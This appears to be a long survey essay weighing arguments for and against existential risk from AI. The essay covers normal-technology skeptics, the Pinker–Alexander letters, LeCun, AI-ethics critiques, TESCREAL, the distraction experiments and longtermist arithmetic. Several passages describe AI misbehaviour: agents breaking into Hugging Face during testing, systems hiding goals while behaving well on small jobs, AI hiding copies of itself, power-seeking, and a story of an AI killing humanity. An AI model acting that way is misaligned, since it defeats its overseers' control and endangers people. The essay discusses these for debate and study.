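Arepo (2026), in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, gives instrumental convergence a low prior because he classes it with sweeping predictions that people make before they have any data, which he says have very rarely come true. He also thinks it is defined too vaguely to have predicted anything in particular. He admits that he is not an expert and that he is generalising from the part of the literature he has read.

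Those who accept the risk reply that nobody can observe an extinction in advance, so direct evidence would always come too late. Some predictions made without direct evidence have been right. The physicist Leo Szilard conceived of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, years before anyone produced one. But he could work from measured quantities and established physics. The theory of what goals advanced AI will have has no comparable measurements or established science behind it, so his success gives no reason to trust it.

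A stricter skeptic may want to leave such forecasts out altogether. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* argues for dismissing low-confidence, long-range forecasts and attending to harms that people can already observe. But reassuring forecasts also carry low confidence, so uncertainty about whether AI will cause a catastrophe is not a reason to conclude that it won't.

Each side can make its demand for evidence more useful by saying what evidence would change its mind. A skeptic who wants observations could name some, such as an AI that keeps hiding copies of itself after its developers have tried to train it not to. A concerned person should also be able to name a result that would lower her estimate of the risk. If neither can name anything, more evidence is unlikely to help.

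### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, offer a full alternative picture of the future in *AI as Normal Technology*. They call AI normal in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal. They expect it to transform society, but as a tool that people can and should keep under control, without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They consider this the median outcome and give no probabilities.

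Their argument starts with how quickly technology spreads. Researchers improve a method, companies turn it into products, people begin to use the products, and organisations then rebuild their work around them. Laboratory progress can be rapid while that last step takes decades. Narayanan gives the example of factory owners who first tried to replace their steam engines with electric power and change nothing else, which did not work well. It took forty years to learn that electric power could be delivered wherever the work was, so a factory could be laid out around an assembly line. The new layout also required new ways to hire and train workers, and new labour laws.

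Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that capability turns directly into power, by which they mean the ability to change one's surroundings. They argue that people have always gained power through tools more than through bigger brains, and will have AI tools too, so the relevant contest is between an AI acting alone and people who use AI. Some tasks also have a limit on performance that no amount of intelligence can raise by much. They expect AI to do little better than trained people at forecasting political events, because so much of politics is chance. In other fields, knowledge comes only from real-world experiments, which are slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous.

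Together, these claims cast doubt on steps 1, 3 and 4 of the argument for existential risk. Narayanan and Kapoor expect supervising AI to make up a growing share of human work. They also find the paper-clip story implausible because someone in it gives enormous power to a machine that has never shown it can follow an ordinary instruction sensibly. A company would see such a machine fail at small jobs long before trusting it with large ones.

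They favour resilience, which means preparing society to absorb shocks whose form nobody can predict. Examples include reporting rules for AI incidents, protection for whistleblowers, and using AI to find and repair weaknesses in software. They also want governments to prioritise reducing uncertainty about where AI is going. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few trusted companies, because this would concentrate power and leave everyone exposed if one of those companies failed. They argue that drastic measures against superintelligence will "make things much worse" if AI turns out to be normal.

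### Replies to the normal-technology view

Slow diffusion gives little protection against a system that does harm before anyone adopts it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so while OpenAI was still testing them. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that resilience is meant for shocks like an attack on a company's computers. Whether that answer is good enough depends on how large the first serious failure is, and the two sides disagree about that.

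The prediction that companies will catch a bad system early depends on the system behaving the same way in small jobs as in large ones. A system with hidden goals might do the small jobs perfectly, which is the worry behind step 4. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem that better testing can address. People who worry about extinction mostly agree that it is an engineering problem but doubt that anyone will solve it in time.

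People with AI tools are also less certain to beat an AI acting alone than it may seem. The tools help only if they work in their users' interests, and a defensive system that came from the same company and the same training as the dangerous one might have the same faults.

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) said the whole view holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity". He gave the example of recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which builds better AI, and so on. He said people should take this possibility seriously, but that he was not "particularly losing sleep over it". He argued that no laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work.

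That may be right about jobs without settling the question of control. Law firms and factories could need decades to adapt even if a self-improving system became dangerous inside one company within months. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that forthcoming models could automate AI research and improve themselves beyond human abilities, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. His forecast is a reason to define Narayanan's condition precisely, though it doesn't prove that this will happen. A skeptic and a concerned person could agree now on what would count as a discontinuity, so that their disagreement would be about something they could both watch for. One candidate is that AI does most of the research at a leading company and the pace of progress there doubles as a result.

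### Are probabilities of extinction too unreliable for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that governments should not base policy on anyone's probability of extinction from AI. An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire by counting past fires, but there are no past extinctions by AI to count. An astronomer can calculate the chance of an asteroid strike from orbits and the laws of motion, but nobody has a comparable model of AI, so the estimates rest on personal judgment. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satirical verdict on the two men's letters, quotes Pinker as calling Alexander's estimates "moods with decimal points".

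It is hard to test anyone's skill at forecasting rare events, so a good forecasting record does not solve the problem. Suppose a nervous forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 1% chance, and a calm forecaster gives each 0.01%. If none of the disasters happens, the calm forecaster looks better. But even if the nervous forecaster's estimates were exactly right, there was a 37% chance that none would happen, so the result is only weak evidence for the calm forecaster, although their estimates differ by a factor of 100.

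The objection is strong, but it applies to an estimate of 0.1% as much as to one of 20%, and a government that does nothing is acting as if the probability were low. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about the median outcome is itself a forecast, and without a probability readers cannot tell how likely they think it is that they are wrong. Even an imprecise estimate can be useful, because it lets two people find out that they disagree.

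Distrust of risk estimates is a stronger objection to expensive policies that make sense only if the risk is high. A decades-long ban on advanced AI might be justified if the risk is 20% and absurd if it is 0.01%, so defending it requires a roughly accurate estimate. Rules that make companies report incidents are inexpensive and would be useful at either figure, so someone who distrusts all the estimates could still support them.

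### The letters between Pinker and Alexander

Pinker and Alexander argued publicly about several of these points in autumn 2026. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) wrote that he found most of the doom scenarios preposterous but admired Alexander and agreed with him about almost everything else. Alexander replied with his own open letter, and Pinker answered at much greater length on 23 November.

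Pinker objects that intelligence is not a single quantity. Alexander answers that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call what the tests have in common *g*. He cites research that finds something similar in rats, primates and birds, and a study in which a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in AI models' scores on tests as different as grammar, trivia and programming. He also recalls a 2017 spoof paper which argued that machines can never be larger than humans because every object is big in some ways and small in others, even though a cruise ship is bigger than a person.

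This is a good answer to the claim that nobody can rank minds. It is a weaker answer to Pinker's other point, that any mind has to learn about the world through observation and experiment. A model could get full marks on every written test and still have to wait months for the results of a drug trial. The 80% figure also describes tests that people chose to write, and success on those tests may not carry over to taking power from a government. In *Pinker on alignment and intelligence*, Hanania discussed a related possibility in an email exchange with Pinker, that intelligence brings diminishing returns. If it does, a machine could be far smarter than any human but only somewhat more powerful.

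Alexander accepts that AI is better than people at some things and worse at others. He expects this to be temporary, because an AI that keeps improving will eventually pass people even at what it does worst. The two men could test part of this by listing tasks that AI is still bad at and predicting when, if ever, it will overtake people at each.

**Whether intelligence brings a drive for power.** Pinker has long mocked the idea that "an intelligent tool will develop an alpha-male lust for domination". Commenters on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* quote this line with dismay and reply that he has missed the argument, because instrumental convergence doesn't depend on an AI having any such lust.

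Pinker starts his November reply by quoting the ending of *AI 2027*, which Alexander helped to write. He puts it under the heading "Really? Really?", the question Alexander had wanted to ask him on stage. In the story, an AI covers prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels for about three months, then kills almost everyone with biological weapons because people have become "too much of an impediment". Pinker presents this as hard to believe. But the AI in the story kills people because it wants the land and they are in the way, not because it has a lust for domination.

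So the objection about alpha males fails against this version of the argument, but Pinker could make a better one. Humans seek power partly because ancestors who did so left more descendants, whereas companies train AI to be useful to customers, and a system that grabbed resources it did not need would be a poor product. People concerned about existential risk reply that companies also train AI to complete long, difficult tasks, and that extra money, access and computing power help with those. Researchers can study which tendency is stronger, at least in today's systems, by giving agents long tasks and checking whether they take more access than the tasks require.

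Alexander accuses Pinker of expecting AI to stop improving at each stage since 2019. In 2022 Gary Marcus pointed out that language models could not work out how many trophies were on a table after someone added one to the two already there. Alexander predicted that larger models would solve such problems and Pinker doubted it, but GPT-4 solved them. In 2023 Pinker noted that models could not infer that someone alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, and wrote of AI, "I doubt it will improve exponentially." Alexander says an unreleased OpenAI model has since solved a famous mathematical problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move.

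IT之家 reports that Pinker admits he underestimated how capable language models would become, and that he did not expect AI companies to release products so recklessly. He finds it ironic that many people driving the AI race come from the community that warned about it.

The record of failed predictions should lower anyone's confidence in further claims that AI is about to stall. It is much weaker evidence about whether a capable AI would seek power, since none of those predictions concerned that. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson treats these questions separately. In the 2022 exchange he sided with Alexander, more impressed by what GPT-3 could do than by its blunders. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he refuses to go on claiming that AI will never do this or that, but he does not fully accept the case for doom.

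People who are concerned about extinction should also be held to their predictions. Pinker notes that Alexander has put the chance of extinction at between one in five and one in three, and that 2027 was the most likely year in the forecast Alexander helped to write. AI 2027 gave that year as the most likely date for AGI, and in its story AI kills humanity in mid-2030, so an uneventful 2027 would not refute it. But it would show that Alexander and his coauthors expected faster progress than occurred, and they should then lower their confidence, much as Alexander wants Pinker to lower his.

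### LeCun's technical objection

LeCun accepts that machines will one day be smarter than people, but denies that large language models will be those machines. These models learn mostly by predicting the next piece of a text. He argues that this does not teach them how the physical world works, so they cannot reliably foresee the effects of an action or plan a long series of actions. He points out that a four-year-old has taken in at least as much data through her eyes as the largest models have from text, and that most of what she has learned is not written down anywhere.

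He has also argued that errors accumulate. If each word a model writes has a 0.1% chance of taking the answer irretrievably off course, an answer of 1,000 words has a 37% chance of staying on course, and one of 10,000 words has almost no chance. The calculation is correct, but it assumes that a model cannot recover from a mistake. Newer models check their work, run their programs and start again when something fails. If Alexander is right about the Navier–Stokes result, a model has completed a very long piece of reasoning without going irretrievably off course. But mathematics is a favourable case, because a proof can be checked line by line. The result would not show how well a model would cope in a factory or a battle, where mistakes are harder to spot and undo.

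Even if LeCun is right, the danger remains, but it comes later and from a different kind of machine. He is trying to build that machine, a system that learns how the world works, predicts the results of its actions and plans. He expects engineers to make it safe by giving it explicit objectives and built-in limits, much as they learned to make jet engines reliable. His critics reply that it is hard to state an objective that captures what people want, as step 2 describes, and that a better planner will be better at finding ways around a badly written limit. Proving to LeCun that language models are impressive would not address this disagreement.

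### Questions that locate the disagreement

The notes to *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (Shermer, 2026), a podcast interview with Pinker, contain three good questions: whether greater intelligence brings a desire for power, what "superintelligence" means, and where the estimates of extinction come from. A person's answers to more specific questions can show which premise to discuss. A skeptic can also put such questions to someone who fears extinction.

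| Question | What the answer can reveal |
|---|---|
| Is AI more like electricity or more like a new species, and how sure are you? | The person's prior, and how much room it leaves for the other view |
| Which important task will AI still do worse than people in twenty years? | Someone who names several probably rejects step 1 |
| Could larger versions of today's models do everything people do, or does that need a new invention? | Someone who expects a new invention may share LeCun's view and still accept the danger later |
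| Would an AI have to want power in order to take it? | Someone who says yes may not have considered instrumental convergence, or may reject it |
| If an AI had bad goals, would its small mistakes give it away first? | Someone who says yes rejects step 4 |
| Could an AI do enormous harm before its makers released it? | Someone who says no may be relying on slow diffusion |
| Do all the routes to disaster you can think of depend on one assumption? | The assumption to discuss before any of the routes |
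| What could happen in the next two years that would double your estimate, or halve it? | What the person accepts as evidence |
| If you came to think extinction was likely, what would you want done differently? | Someone who says "nothing" is not mainly disagreeing about facts |

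## Disagreement over values and distrust of those who warn

If someone would want nothing done differently even after coming to think extinction likely, evidence about AI cannot settle the disagreement. She may think that people already being harmed by automated systems have a stronger claim to help. She may also discount the warning because of who gives it. These reasons often occur together, but they need different responses. Arguing about priorities does not make a company more trustworthy, and a researcher can act in good faith and still have the wrong priorities.

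### The AI ethics critique

On 28 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk, released the open letter. Its signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months (Daily Nous, *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems*, 2023). They wanted labs and outside experts to use the pause to write shared safety rules, and governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. More than 2,000 people signed within days, including Bengio and Elon Musk.

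The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell about the harms of large language models. The four objected in a reply they published on 31 March through DAIR (2023), the research institute Gebru founded.

The reply supported some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks that help people tell real media from synthetic media, but objected that the letter addressed none of the harm AI was already doing. According to the reply, companies were exploiting workers and taking data to make products that enriched a few, synthetic media were spreading and reproducing old forms of oppression, and power was collecting in a few hands, which made inequality worse. The people it named as harmed included immigrants who face automated border controls, workers traumatised by filtering the output of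 AI systems, and artists whose work companies have taken. The reply argued that such people should have a say in decisions about AI, instead of leaving those decisions to technology executives or to academics who depend on Silicon Valley for money.

They also objected to the phrase "powerful digital minds", because it makes a machine seem responsible for what people do with it. Suppose a welfare office buys software that wrongly stops some families' payments. Someone worried about existential risk may ask whether a much more capable version would escape human control. These critics would ask who bought and sold the software and who will repay the families. They therefore called for laws that make companies disclose their training data and model designs, and that hold them accountable for what their products do.

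Mitchell told Reuters that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). According to *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023), others in AI ethics make the sharper charge that elites focus on extinction because AI is unlikely to hurt them unless it hurts everyone else first.

More recent critics have applied the argument to race and to poorer countries. *Whose Safety?* (2026) argues that the "humanity" AI safety aims to save leaves out Black and marginalised people, and that the field's focus on catastrophe has shaped leading AI companies' safety frameworks, which set out the dangers they will guard against. It names Nvidia's framework as one of two exceptions, because that framework covers large-scale unlawful discrimination and sends serious cases to an independent ethics committee. *How could the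 United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* accepts that existential risk deserves some attention but objects to ranking it first. It points out that misinformation was doing damage in Kenya before large language models existed.

This argument holds even if extinction is possible. An ethicist could put the chance at 5% and still hold that companies owe something to the people they are harming now, just as a factory owner who poisons a river cannot excuse himself by paying for asteroid defence. Someone who fears extinction can accept this too, because it implies that companies should repair the harm they do, not that anyone should neglect the risk of extinction.

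### The TESCREAL paper and its critics

In 2024 Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres published a paper about why companies want to build AGI at all. They coined the name TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements:

- transhumanism, which favours using technology to enhance the human body and mind
- extropianism, an early organised form of transhumanism
- singularitarianism, which expects self-improving AI to leave human intelligence far behind
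- cosmism, which hopes to spread through space and re-engineer it
- rationalism, a community that tries to reason and decide better
- effective altruism
- longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority

*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarises Gebru and Torres's argument. Early eugenicists tried to improve the human race by controlling who had children, and twentieth-century eugenicists developed transhumanism. Gebru and Torres trace the bundle's other movements to transhumanism through shared ideas and members. They argue that these movements retain the eugenicists' preoccupation with IQ and their discriminatory attitudes, and that followers promise a utopia and threaten an apocalypse. Sympathetic billionaires have given the movements tens of billions of dollars, which has helped make AGI the goal of much AI research.

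Gebru and Torres think the goal of building AGI is unsafe in itself. Engineers can test a bridge because they know what loads it must carry, but nobody can design proper tests for a system that is supposed to do everything. They also argue that describing the pursuit of AGI as a safety problem lets companies call themselves safety organisations while they sell unsafe products and avoid responsibility for them. They recommend building systems with narrow, well-defined purposes instead.

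In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres, a former longtermist, says that people who fear superintelligence and people who want to hurry towards it imagine the same future of digital minds and space colonies, and that they differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everyone first.

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan finds some use in the label. Eliezer Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, but they share assumptions that an outsider might miss, much as Republicans and Democrats both assume that voters should choose their leaders. But Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven views as if they held them all. An effective altruist may worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman or settle other planets.

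In the 2024 manuscript of *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, the mathematician Olle Häggström, who works mainly on the safety side, accuses Gebru and Torres of quoting Hinton misleadingly. Hinton had said that digital intelligence replacing humans was a more serious threat than bias, but added that bias and discrimination already exist and call for urgent action. Häggström says Gebru and Torres left out this addition. Without it, Hinton appears to dismiss the harms that Gebru studies.

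Where an idea came from is also poor evidence about whether it is true, including the idea that a misaligned superintelligence would be dangerous. Francis Galton, who founded eugenics, developed the statistical concept of correlation, which researchers now use to look for bias in algorithms.

The objection about testing still holds despite these criticisms, because it does not depend on the history, and many safety researchers also worry that nobody can test general systems properly. Häggström, who finds most of the paper uncalled for, concedes that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have endorsed warnings about extinction while racing to develop AI. Someone who brings up TESCREAL may care about eugenics, present-day racism, billionaires' money or untestable products, and it is worth asking which, because only eugenics is a matter of intellectual history.

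### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

In June 2023 the editors of the journal *Nature* told readers to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* breaks this common criticism into four claims: that talk of extinction attracts hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for AI that does not exist yet. Each claim needs evidence that what it describes is happening, that talk of extinction is the cause, and that people facing present harms lose something as a result.

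Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about catastrophic risks from AI. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the results.

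Participants then rated existential and immediate risks. The table gives the effect of the extinction headlines in points on each scale.

| Rating | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks (1 to 5) | +0.28 | not asked | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12* |
| How serious immediate harms would be (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42* | +0.11* |
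| How likely immediate harms are (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36* | +0.07* |

The asterisks mark results that could still be due to chance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested. They had registered 69 in advance, so a few were likely to look significant by chance.

The headlines made AI seem more capable of catastrophe, with no consistent sign that they reduced concern about anything else. Participants in the third experiment rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had read. Only the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment favours the distraction claim, and it narrowly missed significance after correction. The larger third experiment did not repeat that result, and its figures make a fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale unlikely.

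*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* concludes from this study that the distraction claim "simply is not true", which is too strong. Reading five headlines is very different from living through years of coverage. A participant can also rate both extinction and bias eight out of ten, but a foundation cannot give the same grant to two projects. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes, the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

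The evidence about institutional funding and laws is much more limited. Häggström cites Erich Grunewald's review of several indicators from 2023, which suggests that AI ethics gained attention and resources after the warnings of that spring. But ChatGPT and GPT-4 had made everything about AI more prominent, and AI ethics might have gained even more if nobody had mentioned extinction.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* gives two examples from politics. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills against deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. Joe Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. These examples show that politicians did not forget present harms, but not how much more they would have done about them without warnings about extinction. The paper's seven authors, one of whom works for the Future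 of Life Institute, also admit that work on present harms sometimes competes with work on extinction. Removing bias from training data, for instance, might do nothing to prevent extinction.

A better test would be to track the budgets of individual funders. If foundations cut their AI ethics grants after starting AI safety programmes, while similar foundations without such programmes did not, the critics would have the evidence they now lack that safety funding reduces funding for ethics.

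Häggström (2026) argues in the published chapter *On the Troubled Relation Between AI Ethics and AI Safety* that the conflict between the two fields rests mostly on misunderstandings, above all the idea that they compete for a fixed pool of attention and money. Warnings about extinction might instead draw more people and money to AI's effects in general, and AI ethics could benefit. For example, if a $100 million pool grew to $200 million and the share for AI ethics fell from 60% to 40%, its funding would still rise from $60 million to $80 million. A critic who looks at the share and a defender who looks at the amount could therefore correctly reach opposite conclusions about whether AI ethics had lost or gained.

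Häggström expected both communities to accuse each other of stealing attention, but he found that nearly all the demands for the other side to be quiet came from AI ethicists. This doesn't show that ethicists are less tolerant, because a group that feels well funded has less reason to complain about its rivals.

Misunderstanding cannot explain the whole conflict either. Gebru and her co-authors dispute who is responsible for AI and who should decide about it, and more funding would not settle that dispute. Häggström weakens his appeal for unity by speculating about ethicists' psychology. He suggests, for example, that people who see society as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups struggle to understand a danger that would kill everyone equally. Many ethicists will find this as irritating as longtermists find the comparison with eugenics, and for the same reason.

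### What longtermism adds

The Stochastic Parrots reply calls longtermism a dangerous ideology that ignores actual harm. Longtermists argue that preventing extinction is extremely important because far more people could live in the future than are alive today. Fear of extinction from AI does not depend on this philosophy.

Suppose, for illustration, that AI has a 0.1% chance of killing all 8 billion people alive. The expected death toll is then 8 million, about the population of New York City. This is an average, since nobody dies in 999 cases out of 1,000 and everyone dies in the other. The calculation counts only people already alive.

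A longtermist would also count people who will never live if humanity dies out. If 100 million people were born each year for the next million years, that would be 100 trillion people.

| Assumed chance of extinction | Expected deaths among people alive now | Expected loss of future lives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8 million | 100 billion |
| One in a million | 8,000 | 100 million |
| One in a billion | 8 | 100,000 |

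If the chance of catastrophe is 0.1%, the danger to people alive today is already a strong reason to act, provided acting would help. If the chance is tiny, the case for acting depends on longtermism. Longtermism also affects how disasters compare. One that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone are almost equally bad for people alive today, but a longtermist thinks the second is far worse because nobody is left to recover.

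Gebru heard the most extreme form of the argument from an acquaintance back from an effective altruism conference. She told Truthdig that the acquaintance had said, more than ten years earlier, that even a minuscule chance of a hostile superintelligence would make AI the most important thing to work on, because so many people would live in the future. She thought this ridiculous. Brennan answers that people worried about AI generally expect it soon and do not reorganise their lives around a one-in-a-billion chance. Philosophers in these movements mostly treat arguments from tiny probabilities as a paradox to solve. Gebru's acquaintance did argue this way, but a person whose estimate is as high as Alexander's does not need to rely on tiny probabilities.

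Häggström still accepts the longtermist argument but no longer likes to use it in public. Telling ethicists about generations thousands of years away may persuade them that the problem can wait, but he fears that within years AI will kill people alive now.

Longtermism probably depends more on AI risk than the reverse. Thorstad points out that many longtermists name AI as the leading existential risk of this century. If that risk turned out to be negligible, they would have less to work on, and poverty, global health and climate change would look relatively more important.

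### Why critics reject the calculation

Critics can reject the estimate of 8 million expected deaths even though it leaves out future generations. Its most obvious weakness is the 0.1% probability, which nobody measured. If the true chance is one in a million, the expected deaths fall to 8,000.

The calculation also omits whether anyone can reduce the risk. Suppose a safety programme costs $1 billion and removes a thousandth of the 0.1% risk. It would prevent 8,000 expected deaths, at $125,000 each. A health charity that saved a life for every $5,000 would save 200,000 people with the same money. If the safety programme removed a tenth of the risk, it would prevent 800,000 expected deaths and be the better use of the money. A person can therefore accept the estimate of 8 million expected deaths and still refuse to fund AI safety because she doubts that anyone knows how to lower the risk.

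Many people also don't think harms can be added up in this way. A family that lost its welfare payments because of faulty software has a complaint against a particular office and a particular company, and is owed an answer however many expected deaths the same money might prevent elsewhere. Gebru dislikes effective altruism partly for this reason. She told Truthdig that using data to decide how to give is too abstract because it leaves out connection with the people around you.

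Torres also fears that people who believe they are protecting a future paradise will be willing to sacrifice anyone alive now. Brennan replies that large effective altruist funders divide their money between present and future people, and that 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to effective altruists, has consistently advised against harmful jobs. These practices are some reassurance about what longtermists do today, but a government or company could still use the same reasoning to excuse something terrible.

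Still, refusing all calculations of this kind would be odd. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the *Nature* editorial, argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before people can safely ignore it. Most people accept this when they insure a house against fire. According to Brennan, the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance that climate change causes extinction at 0.1%. Anyone who thinks this is a good reason to cut emissions would need to explain why the same chance of extinction from AI is no reason to act.

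### What accelerationists value

Accelerationists worry about the people who will die if useful technology arrives late. Brennan describes Andreessen's view that AI will be the most beneficial invention in history, and that people who delay it will be to blame for the deaths of starving people and sick children. To someone who believes this, the pause letter proposed delaying technology that would save lives.

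Delaying advanced AI could reduce the risk of extinction, but people would die whom the technology could have saved. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose advanced AI would prevent 1% of those deaths, so that a one-year delay would mean 600,000 more deaths. Counting only the roughly 8 billion people alive now, the delay would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 0.0075 percentage points. If AI would prevent half of all deaths, the threshold would be 0.375 points.

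Someone who gives extinction a 10% chance may find either threshold easy to meet. An accelerationist can reply that a pause would not make AI safer, or would make it more dangerous by giving the lead to a less careful country. The two should then discuss what a year's delay would achieve, a narrower question than whether AI will kill everyone. They may also disagree about whether to count future people. A longtermist, who does count them, will think almost any delay worthwhile if it makes extinction less likely.

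Many accelerationists also fear that rules meant to prevent disaster would leave a few companies or governments in control of AI. Start-ups cannot hire a hundred lawyers to satisfy a licensing authority, as a large company can. LeCun, whom Häggström counts as an accelerationist, shares the fear of centralised control. AI ethicists fear concentrated power too, but they see regulation as a way to restrain powerful companies, while accelerationists expect those companies to write the rules. A safety group that wants the support of either community should be able to explain how its proposal would affect a company with ten employees.

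### The suspicion that warnings are marketing

A company that warns that its product might end the world is also telling investors that the product is extraordinarily powerful. Critics suspect that companies issue such warnings for this reason. They add that the warnings let executives present themselves as guardians of humanity and draw attention away from complaints about existing products.

There is some evidence to support distrust of AI companies that warn of extinction. The heads of the leading labs signed the 2023 extinction statement and kept building AI. In 2024, whistleblowers complained to the American financial regulator that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning the authorities about safety risks. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* treats the complaint as a sign that OpenAI wanted less discussion of every kind of harm, and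 so was not using extinction as a distraction. But a critic would expect a company to issue general warnings about the future while discouraging specific ones about itself.

Other evidence counts against the theory that AI companies talk about extinction to attract investment or avoid regulation. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the simplest explanation is that the product impressed investors. Tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of what they sold. Talk of extinction is a risky way to avoid regulation, because it gives governments a reason to regulate. The theory also does not explain the warnings of Hinton, who left Google mainly so that he could criticise the industry freely.

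The chief executive of an AI company may truly fear extinction, profit from saying so, and believe that his company is the safest one to build the technology. Skeptics have good reason to give his testimony less weight than Hinton's, but they would be wrong to treat his profits as evidence that AI is harmless. The same caution applies to accelerationists, since Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies and would gain from weaker rules.

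### Funding and a closed research culture

The Musk Foundation gave the Future of Life Institute about €3.5 million in 2021, making it the institute's largest listed donor, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. Musk signed the pause letter and launched his own AI company, xAI, less than four months later. So Mitchell's complaint to Reuters that the letter served the institute's supporters was reasonable. But those supporters' interests can't explain most of the signatures. Gebru and her co-authors were dismayed by how many computing professionals had signed, and few of those signatories can have expected to gain anything from Musk.

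Gebru objects to the money more broadly. She told Truthdig that she could once ignore people who worried about superintelligence, because they were on the fringe. They are now behind much of the funding in her field, and she gives the example of Anthropic, which received hundreds of millions of dollars from effective altruists. She feels they are preventing her from doing her job. According to TIME, her institute's research includes the AI industry's dependence on badly paid and insecure workers. An argument about the probability of extinction would not address this grievance. A funder could respond by paying for independent research on present harms and letting someone else choose the projects.

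Funding can determine which claims have full-time researchers to defend them, though not whether those claims are true. *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and four co-authors, examines how this works in overlapping communities rooted in effective altruism, longtermism and the study of existential risk, which sustain each other through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. Someone could discover the subject on a forum, get career advice from its members, win a prize they judge and join an organisation they run, without having to convince anyone who rejects the premise that AI poses an existential risk.

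This is a good reason not to treat agreement within the community as independent confirmation, but it doesn't show that the community is wrong. Many research fields started in small networks of enthusiasts. The AI Impacts surveys of researchers who published at the main AI conferences also suggest that concern about extinction exists well outside this community. The charge of insularity applies to AI ethicists too, since researchers in both communities work mostly with others in their own.

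### Earning trust

People who warn about AI have taken a few steps that address particular complaints. Pranksters added false signatures to the pause letter, including those of LeCun and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. The Future of Life Institute then began to verify each new name, PC Gamer reports. Häggström says near the start of his essay that his heart is on the safety side, so readers can allow for that leaning. There is little evidence on whether such steps change how critics see the people who take them.

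Promises are unlikely to persuade someone who suspects marketing, because a company that was only marketing would make them too. Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence. An AI company could publish its training data, as the Stochastic Parrots reply demanded, or free its employees to speak to regulators. A safety group could use its time and political influence to support a measure against a present harm before it asks an ethics group for anything. In December 2022, Alexander urged the two communities to get on the same side, arguing that companies that cannot stop a chatbot from producing racist insults cannot control a more dangerous system either. Some groups have since formed alliances without waiting to trust each other.

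Critics can also earn trust by quoting opponents in full, separating what a company's chief executive wants from what a worried academic believes, and saying which facts would make them take the risk of extinction more seriously. A safety researcher who has just been told that his work descends from eugenics is unlikely to ask about the families who lost their welfare payments.

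## Structured argument between skeptics and the concerned

Safety researchers and their critics have little reason to quote each other fairly when they argue in public. An organiser can change that by having each side restate the other's view before answering it, and by asking both what evidence would move them. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman pioneered this method, called adversarial collaboration, because scholars in his field kept failing to address each other's arguments. *Bioethics and the value of disagreement* lists four steps: opponents work out exactly where they disagree, agree on what evidence would settle it, gather that evidence together, and publish the result whichever side it favours.

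Nobody can run an experiment on human extinction, so the method needs adapting. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried two versions, a tournament for 169 people in 2022 and an eight-week debate about AI among 22 people in 2023.

### The 2022 persuasion tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, brought together superforecasters and specialists in the risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the organisers wanted to know whether people with opposing views could change each other's forecasts, and whether those who were more accurate about the near future tended to share a particular view of the distant future.

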